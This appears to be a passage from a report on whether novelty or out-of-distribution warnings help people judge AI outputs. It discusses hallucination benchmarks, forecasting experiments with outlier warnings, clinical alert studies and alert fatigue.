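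Scoring the answer instead of the question may help. A model that doesn't know the heating value will probably spread its probability over several numbers, which raises the perplexity of whichever one it writes. Like the softmax score, this measures confidence in the answer rather than novelty. A long answer can also dilute the signal. If 19 tokens of a 20-token sentence have a probability of 95% and the crucial number has 10%, the sentence's perplexity is 1.18. A correct sentence whose 20 tokens each have a probability of 80%, because the model could have phrased it in other ways, has a perplexity of 1.25. A threshold between the two would flag the correct sentence but not the guess.

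Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and their benchmark measures how often models guess in this situation. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

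The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of its answers are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cannot be compared with those from 2025, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones.

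The firm also publishes an index equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures we can work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

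All three models received the same questions, so a detector that uses only the question would flag the same ones for each model, even though Opus 5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers as Argon. A distance computed from a model's own features could work better, since those features might reflect whether the model recognises the subject. Artificial Analysis tested the models without novelty detectors, so its results don't show how much better that could work.

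Argon's results show that a model can be good at recognizing when it doesn't know something. It declined about half of the questions, and 96% of the clear answers it gave were right. "I don't know" warns the user, and here it tracked errors far more closely than any novelty flag discussed so far. But Argon answered 17 fewer questions correctly than Opus 5.5. Some of that difference may come from questions that Argon could have answered but declined, and the published figures don't separate these from questions it couldn't have answered.

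### Right once and wrong the next time

Errors on ordinary questions also have causes other than missing knowledge. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy. In one task, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

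On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

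These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original task only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

If a model answers the same question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, a novelty detector that computes a fixed score from the input must flag both answers or neither. Better features can't remove this limit. Close variants of an input pose nearly the same problem, because a detector sensitive enough to separate two similar pictures of mugs would presumably flag many other harmless differences.

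A program could instead ask the model the same question several times and show a warning when the answers disagree. This takes several times as much computing, and it would miss a variant that the model gets wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this method would still catch some errors that no input score can.

A model that is consistent on easy tasks may also still guess when it doesn't have the facts. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result in the exam, at 92.4%. In Artificial Analysis' test, the same model guessed on 59% of the facts it didn't get right, and a developer couldn't predict either result from the other.

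### A bot with one job

Novelty flags make more sense when a developer has deliberately narrowed the domain. For example, a broadband company with a support bot can use its record of past requests to define what is familiar, and general web text as the background. A customer's request for a poem or for advice about a rash should look much more like the background than like the record.

The BBC summarizer is some evidence that this can work. Its relative distance had an AUROC of 0.998 on Reddit stories. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimates, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of familiar texts would catch about 96% of the stories. If the bot did equally well and 50 of 1,000 requests were off-topic, it would flag about 48 of them and nine or ten ordinary requests, so more than four in five flags would be justified. That is far better than the novelty detectors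 did on near classes in ImageNet, where they had to tell new kinds of bird from familiar ones.

Support requests may be harder for the detector than Reddit stories, because they are often only a sentence long. Ren and colleagues noted that their translation data sets, which consist of sentences, differed less from one another than their document data sets did, and some of the translation results were much worse. A company would need to test the detector on real requests before relying on these numbers.

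The flag would also differ from the warning beside a chest X-ray, because an off-topic request doesn't imply a wrong answer. A general chat model might write a good poem for the customer, but the company may still want the bot to decline because it doesn't want to pay for poems or be responsible for medical advice. The message can tell the customer that the bot handles only broadband questions. The customer then knows what to do next, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is reliable. If the bot runs on a small model fine-tuned on support requests, a flag may also predict errors, as it did for summaries.

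The detector would help much less with a customer who asks about the cancellation fee on a contract that the company stopped selling in 2019. This request closely resembles those in the record, so the detector wouldn't flag it. If the bot has no information about the old contract, it may invent a fee, and the customer, having received no warning, could cancel because of it.

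## Forecasters who were told when the data were outliers

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, is the first study in this report to measure what people do when they see a novelty warning. Its participants corrected an AI's forecasts. Harvard Business School listed a first version in February 2024, and *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* has since published the final one.

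In the online experiments, participants received an AI's prediction and could adjust it before giving their own. Some cases were inliers (familiar inputs) and others were outliers (unfamiliar ones). The ideal adjustment was small on inliers and larger on outliers, where the AI did worse. The researchers suspected that people would adjust the predictions by too similar an amount on both, which they call naïve adjusting behavior.

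### One correction for every day

An invented example shows the errors this habit causes. The owner of an ice-cream stand uses a program that predicts daily sales and was trained only on days of up to 30°C. On ordinary days its prediction is 5 ice creams too low, because a school has since opened next door. On hotter days it is 45 too low. The owner should therefore add 5 on ordinary days and 45 on hot ones. If she adds 25 every day, her forecasts are 20 too high on ordinary days and 20 too low on hot ones.

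Could she do better with a different compromise? Let b_in and b_out be the amounts by which the program is too low on inliers and outliers, and let s be the share of outliers. If she always adds the same amount a, somewhere between the two, her average deviation from the best prediction is

$$D(a) = (1-s)(a - b_{\text{in}}) + s\,(b_{\text{out}} - a)$$

When half of the days are hot, a cancels out and the average deviation is (45 − 5)/2 = 20, whatever compromise she chooses. When only one day in ten is hot, the best single correction is 5. Her average deviation is then 4, all of it from the hot days, when she is off by 40. An owner who chose the single correction that worked best overall would therefore ignore the hot days, when the program most needed correcting.

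### People who saw both kinds of case

In the first experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*, some participants saw only inliers, some only outliers, and some both. Those who saw both deviated from the optimal prediction by 143% to 176% more than those who saw only one kind.

Participants who saw only outliers came much closer to the best prediction than those who saw a mixture of outliers and other cases, even though the AI performed worst on outliers. People could therefore correct for a large error in the AI's prediction reasonably well when it was always there. Their main difficulty was changing the correction from one case to the next.

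### Warnings and endorsements

The second experiment used two messages, a warning that a case's feature values made it an outlier and an endorsement stating that they made it an inlier. Warnings reduced the average deviation from the optimal prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

These percentages can be combined with those from the first experiment to estimate how much of the problem remained. The table assumes that participants without messages did equally badly in both experiments:

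| Messages shown to people who saw both kinds | Deviation, compared with people who saw only one kind |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 to 2.8 times |
| Endorsements | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| Warnings | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| Both | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

On this estimate, the two messages together removed roughly four fifths of the extra deviation that came from mixing the cases, which is a large effect for one or two sentences of on-screen text.

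Adding endorsements to warnings reduced the remaining deviation by about a fifth (from 65% of the original to 51%). This is a little surprising, because if every outlier carries a warning, a participant who understood the system could have worked out that a case without one was an inlier. People apparently infer less from the absence of a message than they could, or they aren't sure that the system would have warned them. This matters for the many programs that show a message only when something is wrong.

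The 49% is a reduction in the distance from the best possible prediction, not from actual sales, which also vary for reasons nobody can foresee. Suppose sales scatter around the best prediction with a standard deviation of 30 ice creams. If the owner's forecast is off by 20 from the best prediction, her typical (root-mean-square) forecast error is √(30² + 20²), or about 36. Reducing the 20 by 49% lowers the typical error to about 32, an improvement of 12%. If sales varied more unpredictably, the owner would notice less of a benefit in her accounts.

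### Just outside the training range

Near the edge of the training data, a correct warning can make a forecast worse, because a warning that is either on or off is the same at 31°C as at 40°C. At 31°C the program may be hardly worse than usual, say 8 too low. An owner who normally adds 25 would overshoot by 17, but one who has learned to add 35 after a warning would overshoot by 27.

DiSorbo and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with what they call "fringeliers", cases whose features lie just outside the range of the training data. They found that warnings and endorsements were robust to such cases.

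Unlike near OOD images, fringeliers are easy to detect, since any program can check that 31 is more than 30. The difficult part is deciding how much that difference matters, which is left to the user.

### What an imperfect detector would do to the gain

These experiments test only the last of the three conditions for a useful warning, whether people decide better with it. The other two hold by design. The messages depend on known feature values, so no outlier is missed because of a detector error, and the AI needs larger corrections on outliers.

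It is reasonable to assume the first condition for a forecast based on a few recorded quantities, such as temperature and price, because a program can compare each one with its range in the training data. But this check can miss an unusual combination. The ice-cream program's training data may include days at 28°C and days in December, but no December day at 28°C. Photographs and text usually have no comparable list of quantities to check.

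The example can show roughly how much an imperfect detector would cost. Suppose that with both messages the owner adds 35 on days marked as outliers and 15 on days marked as inliers. She is then off by 10 whenever the message is right, half as much as without messages, which is close to the measured effect. When the message is wrong, she is off by 30. If the detector flags a share d of the hot days and a share f of the ordinary ones, and the two kinds are equally common, her average deviation is

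$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[10d + 30(1-d)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(1-f) + 30f\right] = 20 - 10\,(d-f)$$

The gain is proportional to the difference between the two rates. A perfect detector would halve the deviation. The chest X-ray detector of Zamzmi and colleagues, with rates of about 89% and 11%, would reduce it by 39%. InterNeg, with rates of 39% and 5% on the NINCO images, would reduce it by 17%. Both figures generously assume that the owner keeps believing the messages after many of them have turned out to be wrong.

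An endorsement can leave the owner worse off than no message. If the program endorses its prediction on a hot day, she adds 15 and is off by 30, but with no message she would have been off by 20. An endorsement may also make people less careful. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A confident prediction isn't the same as an endorsement, but both signal that there is little left to check.

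The second condition can also fail. If the program's predictions were only 5 too low on hot days as well, an owner who added 35 after each warning would turn good predictions into ones that were 30 too high. The runway detector came close to this in light fog.

### Defendants and biographies without a warning

A warning is unnecessary if people already notice that a case is unlike the AI's training data and adjust how much they rely on its answer. Before the forecasting experiments, researchers had already studied whether people do this. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people's reliance on machine-learning models under covariate shift. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran a large experiment with both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

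People who decide with an AI's help usually do better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. Most experiments on this draw their test cases from the same data as the AI's training cases, which is the best possible situation for the AI. Liu and colleagues thought people would contribute more on unfamiliar cases, where the patterns the AI learned might no longer hold.

The study used three tasks. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. The AI, a simple linear classifier, learned only from defendants above a certain age for the two court tasks and only from longer texts for the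 biographies, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were out of distribution.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online in the United States, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The researchers divided them into six groups of 216. One group worked without any AI help. The others first studied examples with the AI's predictions and highlighted features, and three of these groups also saw its predictions while they made their own decisions. None of the groups received a novelty warning. The table gives the accuracy of the group without AI help and of the AI on the same cases:

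| Task | Unfamiliar cases | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | Under 25 | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Under 26 | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | Under 281 characters | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI was less accurate on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, partly because Liu and colleagues tried various ways of dividing the data and chose the ones with the largest drop in accuracy. When they divided the pretrial data by gender instead of age, the AI's accuracy differed by only 1%, so a warning that a defendant's gender was unfamiliar would have been accurate but almost useless. For the biographies, the difference was 3%.

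Even with the chosen divisions, a perfect novelty warning would have been a weak predictor of error. In the pretrial task, the AI was wrong on 45.0% of young defendants and on 38.3% of an equal mix of young and older defendants. The ratio of these rates, or lift, is 1.2. The lifts in the other two tasks are 1.1 and 1.2. If unfamiliar cases were very rare, the lift could approach the ratio of the error rate on unfamiliar cases to the rate on familiar ones, but that ratio is below 1.5 in every task.

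It is also unclear what a warned participant should have done. Someone who ignored the AI on every unfamiliar case would have gained about one percentage point on pretrial violations, lost between one and two on reoffending, and lost eight on professions. When the ice-cream owner is warned, she should clearly add to the program's forecast, because it is too low. But a warning on a yes-or-no prediction doesn't indicate the direction of the error, and the person who reads it may have no better answer.

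### Whether people noticed the shift

People were less accurate than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks, with or without its help. They were also less accurate on unfamiliar biographies. Some groups were slightly more accurate than the AI on young defendants, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap between people and the AI was smaller on unfamiliar cases in nearly every comparison.

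Later experiments have mostly confirmed this disappointing result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself, pools 54 experiments that compared human-AI teams with the better of the two working alone. The teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse, or 0.20 worse when the experiments with the most extreme results are excluded. Across 451 experiments, teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone.

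The gap would shrink even if people noticed nothing and carried on as before while the AI got worse, so Liu and colleagues measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI. In the two court tasks, agreement was about ten percentage points lower for young defendants than for older ones. In the pretrial task, people were also less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues concluded that people seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong about young defendants.

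One problem with this reading is that agreement on pretrial violations also fell significantly in the group that had no AI help, and those participants can't have been reacting to the AI. On reoffending, agreement fell significantly in all three groups that decided without seeing the AI's predictions, but in only one of the three that saw them. If people had noticed that the AI was unreliable on this data, the fall should have been clearest among those who could see its predictions.

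Lower accuracy alone explains some of the fall in agreement. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently on the pretrial task, they would agree on 54% of familiar cases and 51% of unfamiliar ones. The rest of the fall may have occurred because the AI applied a pattern from older defendants to younger ones, while people used common sense and did not.

With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the AI slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar texts, though the difference was mostly within two percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI more because a short text left them less sure of their own judgement, although those who worked alone were more accurate on the short texts (68.4% against 63.5%). If this explanation is right, an unfamiliar input can make users less confident as well as making the AI less reliable, so they rely on the AI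 more when they have reason to rely on it less.

On unfamiliar biographies, the three groups that saw the AI's predictions also gave the same wrong answers as the AI significantly more often than the three groups that didn't. The predictions still improved people's accuracy on most biographies, because they were usually right. On the court tasks, they didn't significantly change accuracy.

Explanations didn't solve this. Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and watch the prediction change, which might have shown them how the AI treated young people. These participants were more likely to say that the AI's help was useful, but they were no more accurate than participants with ordinary highlights and no less likely to accept its wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, they named age more often as an important factor in their decisions and prior convictions less often,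 although prior convictions were the better predictor.

Interviews with 15 students, who thought aloud as they worked, suggest that people overrule an AI when a reason it highlights contradicts their intuition. One participant thought the AI had the effect of violent offences backwards, because the AI associated these offences with keeping the terms of release. Liu and colleagues think the pattern may be real, since people facing serious consequences may restrain themselves. The students were checking whether the AI's reasons made sense to them, but a reason can look odd on a familiar case or sensible on an unfamiliar one.

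### Telling users what the AI gets wrong

A message can describe the AI's performance instead of the novelty of the input. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people details of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants worked on detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. This resembles combining warnings with endorsements, but it doesn't require assuming that unfamiliar means unreliable, because the developer has measured the AI's reliability on each group.

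The weakness of stating an error rate is that someone has to measure it first. A developer can't say how often an AI misjudges defendants under 25 without testing it on some, and by then could probably have included such defendants in the training data. The main advantage of a novelty warning is that it can be given for inputs nobody anticipated.

People may also learn from experience how far to trust a warning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to predict whether an AI's answers were correct. For some, the AI's stated confidence was accurate, and for others it was too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence went with wrong answers. Participants learned to interpret the signal in all four conditions. If this carries over to novelty warnings, users of the runway detector would eventually learn to disregard flags in light fog, and the ice-cream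 owner would learn how much to add at 31°C. Learning would be easier for her than for someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because she sees her sales the same evening, while the defendant's outcome may not be known for two years.

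## Physicians and alerts on unusual chest X-rays

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed physicians mock-up slides of an AI pneumonia assistant. Each slide had a chest X-ray, the AI's yes-or-no prediction and its confidence. On some slides, a red box with a short phrase marked the X-ray as unlike the training data.

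### Eight physicians and a mock-up

Four radiologists and four physicians from other fields each judged 26 X-rays while thinking aloud. The predictions came from a real network, but the researchers, rather than a detector, chose which images to flag as novel. They picked X-rays with large black borders that looked like children's X-rays, and an intensive-care nurse confirmed the resemblance. They changed the AI's correct answer to a wrong one for one of these images because they had too few wrong answers. Each physician saw the novelty alert on only two X-rays, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Other X-rays had alerts for very high confidence, very low confidence, and heat maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs.

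All four non-radiologists wanted the novelty alert in a future system, and three of them thought it had improved how they used the AI. Only one radiologist agreed on either point. With so few people, this difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. If profession made no difference and five of the eight wanted the alert, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven.

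Four participants disregarded the AI's answer because of the alert. One explained that the image seemed to be "outside the training model". Another reasoned that the AI had seen few children, so its answer deserved less confidence, which is the interpretation a designer would want. But one participant called the alert "more of a nuisance than anything" because it sounded like an excuse, and another had to read it several times to understand it. A longer version with sample images from the training data didn't help much either.

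Radensky and colleagues suggest that the non-radiologists liked the alert more because they relied more on the AI. An experiment with mammograms makes this plausible. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A warning that made readers ignore every wrong suggestion could therefore have raised that share by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and about 37 among very experienced ones.

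Another possible reason is that radiologists can already see that a chest belongs to a child, so if the hospital has told them the AI was trained on adults' X-rays, the alert adds nothing. An alert would be more useful for differences that people can't see, such as a change in how a scanner processes its images, but the mock-ups didn't include any.

One participant objected that the AI's stated confidence "really says everything that I need to know". The earlier comparisons of image classifiers partly support this, since softmax confidence usually predicted errors on altered images better than novelty scores did. But confidence can be high on an unfamiliar image. For example, the AI gave the four-month-old girl's normal thymus an abnormality score of 88%.

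Some doctors want software to indicate when it can't give a reliable answer. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

### What the follow-up tested

Radensky and colleagues then ran an experiment with 33 radiologists and found no gain in accuracy from alerts. The experiment tested only the alerts for very high and very low confidence, which the radiologists in the first study had liked best. The other alerts seemed to need a lot of redesign. Neither study measured whether the novelty alert made anyone more accurate.

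Each radiologist read nine X-rays with an AI assistant that showed alerts and nine with one that didn't. They rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, then rated their suspicion again after seeing the AI's answer. In each set of nine, two answers had unusually high confidence and two had unusually low confidence, and one of each pair was wrong. The researchers measured how far the second rating moved toward the correct answer. The alerts made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the radiologists showed no significant preference for the assistant that had them.

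The alerts had little chance to help in this experiment. The researchers kept only X-rays on which five experts agreed, to get reliable labels, and these were probably the easy ones. Before they saw the AI's answer, participants were already right on an average of seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence. That leaves about one wrong first answer per radiologist, or roughly 16 in the whole experiment that an alert could have helped correct. Alerts could also have stopped the AI from leading people away from correct answers, but they seem to have changed few reactions of any kind. The published test statistics imply that in each of the four comparisons, fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists moved by a different amount with the alert than without it.

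The alerts also repeated what was already on the screen. Radensky and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist who reads "99%" doesn't need an alert to know that the confidence is high. A novelty alert would add information that the confidence figure doesn't show, so the experiment is weak evidence against such alerts.

### More suspicion without more accuracy

A warning that makes people more suspicious of the AI may not improve their decisions. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults two difficult visual tasks: telling similar animals apart and judging which of two photographs showed more people. Participants answered some questions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and short videos about the AI, its training data and its performance.

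In the crowd task, half of the AI's wrong answers were about photographs that were dark, blurry or otherwise damaged, which the researchers called abnormal. Although no message pointed this out, people rejected wrong answers more often on these photographs (40.6% of the time) than on normal-looking ones (30.3%). They rejected correct answers 9.6% of the time. But the videos didn't improve accuracy, even on the abnormal photographs.

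Both findings can hold because they rest on different comparisons. The difference in rejection rates is between abnormal and normal photographs, while the accuracy result is based on comparing people who had information about the AI with people who didn't. People may notice that a photograph is dark and become more careful without any video, in which case the video may add nothing. People who watched the videos tended to follow the AI more.

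The extra suspicion was also far too small to undo the harm from bad advice. Each question had two possible answers, so people who rejected a wrong recommendation answered correctly. They did so on 40.6% of the abnormal photographs that the AI got wrong. Without a recommendation, people were right on 71.4% of the questions that the AI got wrong, counting both normal and abnormal photographs.

In the animal task, "abnormal" meant that the AI gave low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals, not that the picture looked odd. People rejected 28.4% of these wrong answers, compared with 15.4% of the others. After watching the video that showed the probabilities, people with more mathematical knowledge tended to reject the bad advice more often and people with less tended to accept it more often, which suggests that a technically accurate message can mislead some readers. However, most of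 these differences were not significant.

A real warning has another problem, which this experiment couldn't show because the AI was wrong on every abnormal question. Suppose the AI errs on a share e of the warned inputs. The warning makes users reject an additional share r_w of its wrong answers and an additional share r_c of its correct ones. On a question with two possible answers, accuracy on the warned inputs changes by

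$$\Delta = e\,r_w - (1-e)\,r_c$$

At the 25% error rate assumed earlier, a model gives 250 wrong answers and 750 correct ones on 1,000 children's X-rays that trigger a warning. If the warning leads doctors to reject another 20% of the wrong answers, they correct 50 errors. If it also leads them to reject another 10% of the correct answers, they make 75 new errors. They follow bad advice less often, but their accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points. At this error rate, the warning improves accuracy only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than three times as much as the rate for correct ones.

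### A general caution as the alternative

A developer could skip the detector and tell every user once that the AI makes mistakes. This warning applies equally to all inputs, so its lift is exactly 1, but it may still encourage people to check the answers. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in three experiments with students and online volunteers, not doctors.

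Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the correct answer for 50 of 60 samples. It was always wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60/40 mix of colours (mostly dark in two experiments and mostly light in the other). Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had adopted its bias.

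In the first experiment, the message gave the AI's accuracy as either "20% wrong" or "80% correct". In the other two, it explained that AI systems are not infallible and that "they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment | Message at the start | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
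|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General caution | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General caution | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General caution, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general caution nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. In the pooled data from both experiments, it reduced errors from about 32% to 24%. People without the AI were wrong only 4% of the time, so even cautioned participants made many errors because of the AI's advice.

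Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the caution reduced the bias that remained after the AI was turned off. By then, the cautioned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI, while the uncautioned group did. But the cautioned and uncautioned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for a lasting benefit comes mostly from the second experiment.

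In the third experiment, 85% of the cautioned group said they had noticed errors in the AI's answers. They estimated its error rate at 20% on average, close to the true 17%, yet they still followed the AI on about a third of the samples it got wrong. A message that appeared only on the 60/40 samples might have helped them more, because it would have shown them which samples to check.

This is the main argument for a novelty warning over a general caution, but it depends on the detector. If the detector's lift is near 1, as the runway monitor's was on ordinary images, a novelty warning is no better than a general caution at showing people which answers to check. It could even do harm if people checked less carefully whenever it was absent. The outlier warnings in the forecasting experiments did help, but the experiments compared them only with showing no message. To find out whether "this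 input is unfamiliar" helps people more than "this AI makes mistakes", an experiment would need a group for each message and a detector with realistic errors.

### Calibrated confidence

Confidence labels also vary from one answer to the next. Unlike a novelty flag, they are supposed to show directly how likely an answer is to be right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles.

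The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its answers were labeled high confidence if correct and low confidence if wrong, and by 2 points when the labels were reversed. Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions well calibrated and miscalibrated, but their standard for good calibration is much stricter than the usual one. Normally, an AI is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In the well-calibrated puzzles, every answer labeled "low" was wrong, which a real system can't achieve. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference in accuracy gains may come from the puzzles.

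The 20 points are therefore better read as what a nearly perfect signal could achieve than as a forecast for real confidence scores. The experiment also shows that a needless warning can do harm. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, a "low" label left them with a wrong final answer more often than a right one, while the reverse was true with a "high" label. A novelty warning on a correct answer could have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test one.

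### Withholding the answer

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a novelty alert affects doctors' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which the AI withheld doubtful answers. In it, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided whether to treat patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

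Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with an AI. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect detector, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct.

On decisions where the AI's prediction was mostly wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. Withholding the prediction restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then failed significantly more often to treat conditions that needed treatment than when they worked without an AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

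Before starting, everyone in this group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so they should have known that the message did not mean "no". Perhaps some still took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, particularly when the AI displayed predictions for the patient's other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this illness may do more harm than overtreating it.

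A novelty detector would make withholding less attractive because more of the withheld predictions could be correct. In this experiment, 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. But if a hospital withheld the AI's predictions on all children's X-rays and 25% of those were wrong, doctors would lose three correct predictions for every wrong one. The physicians in the mock-up study were also divided about withholding. Of the six whom Radensky and colleagues asked, two did not want an answer from the AI when it was less reliable, and four still wanted one in at least some situations.

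### Alert fatigue

Hospital software already produces many warnings, and staff who see too many may stop paying attention. Researchers call this alert fatigue and often measure it by the override rate, the share of alerts that a clinician dismisses or decides not to follow. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

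The detector of Zamzmi and colleagues would produce a similar proportion of unhelpful warnings in the hospital that rarely sees children. The number of warnings would be more manageable, at roughly one for every eight or nine X-rays, but a radiologist who checked the first ten warnings would often find that none concerned a child.

False alerts can also make clinicians less responsive to true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) summarises a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received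 fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance at a single point in time, so the study can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

However, a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped thinking, because an override may be a justified decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. For 650 of these overrides, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses to a warning, though the doctors may not always have followed through.

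The other data set covers alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly because of their genes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign of growing alert fatigue. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% for those who had not. They apparently assumed that earlier use meant less risk.

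These alerts warned clinicians of a specific danger and usually implied what to do about it. A novelty warning is vaguer, and its override rate would be hard to interpret. A doctor who rereads the X-ray and then agrees with the AI has responded well to the warning, but in the records looks the same as one who ignored it.

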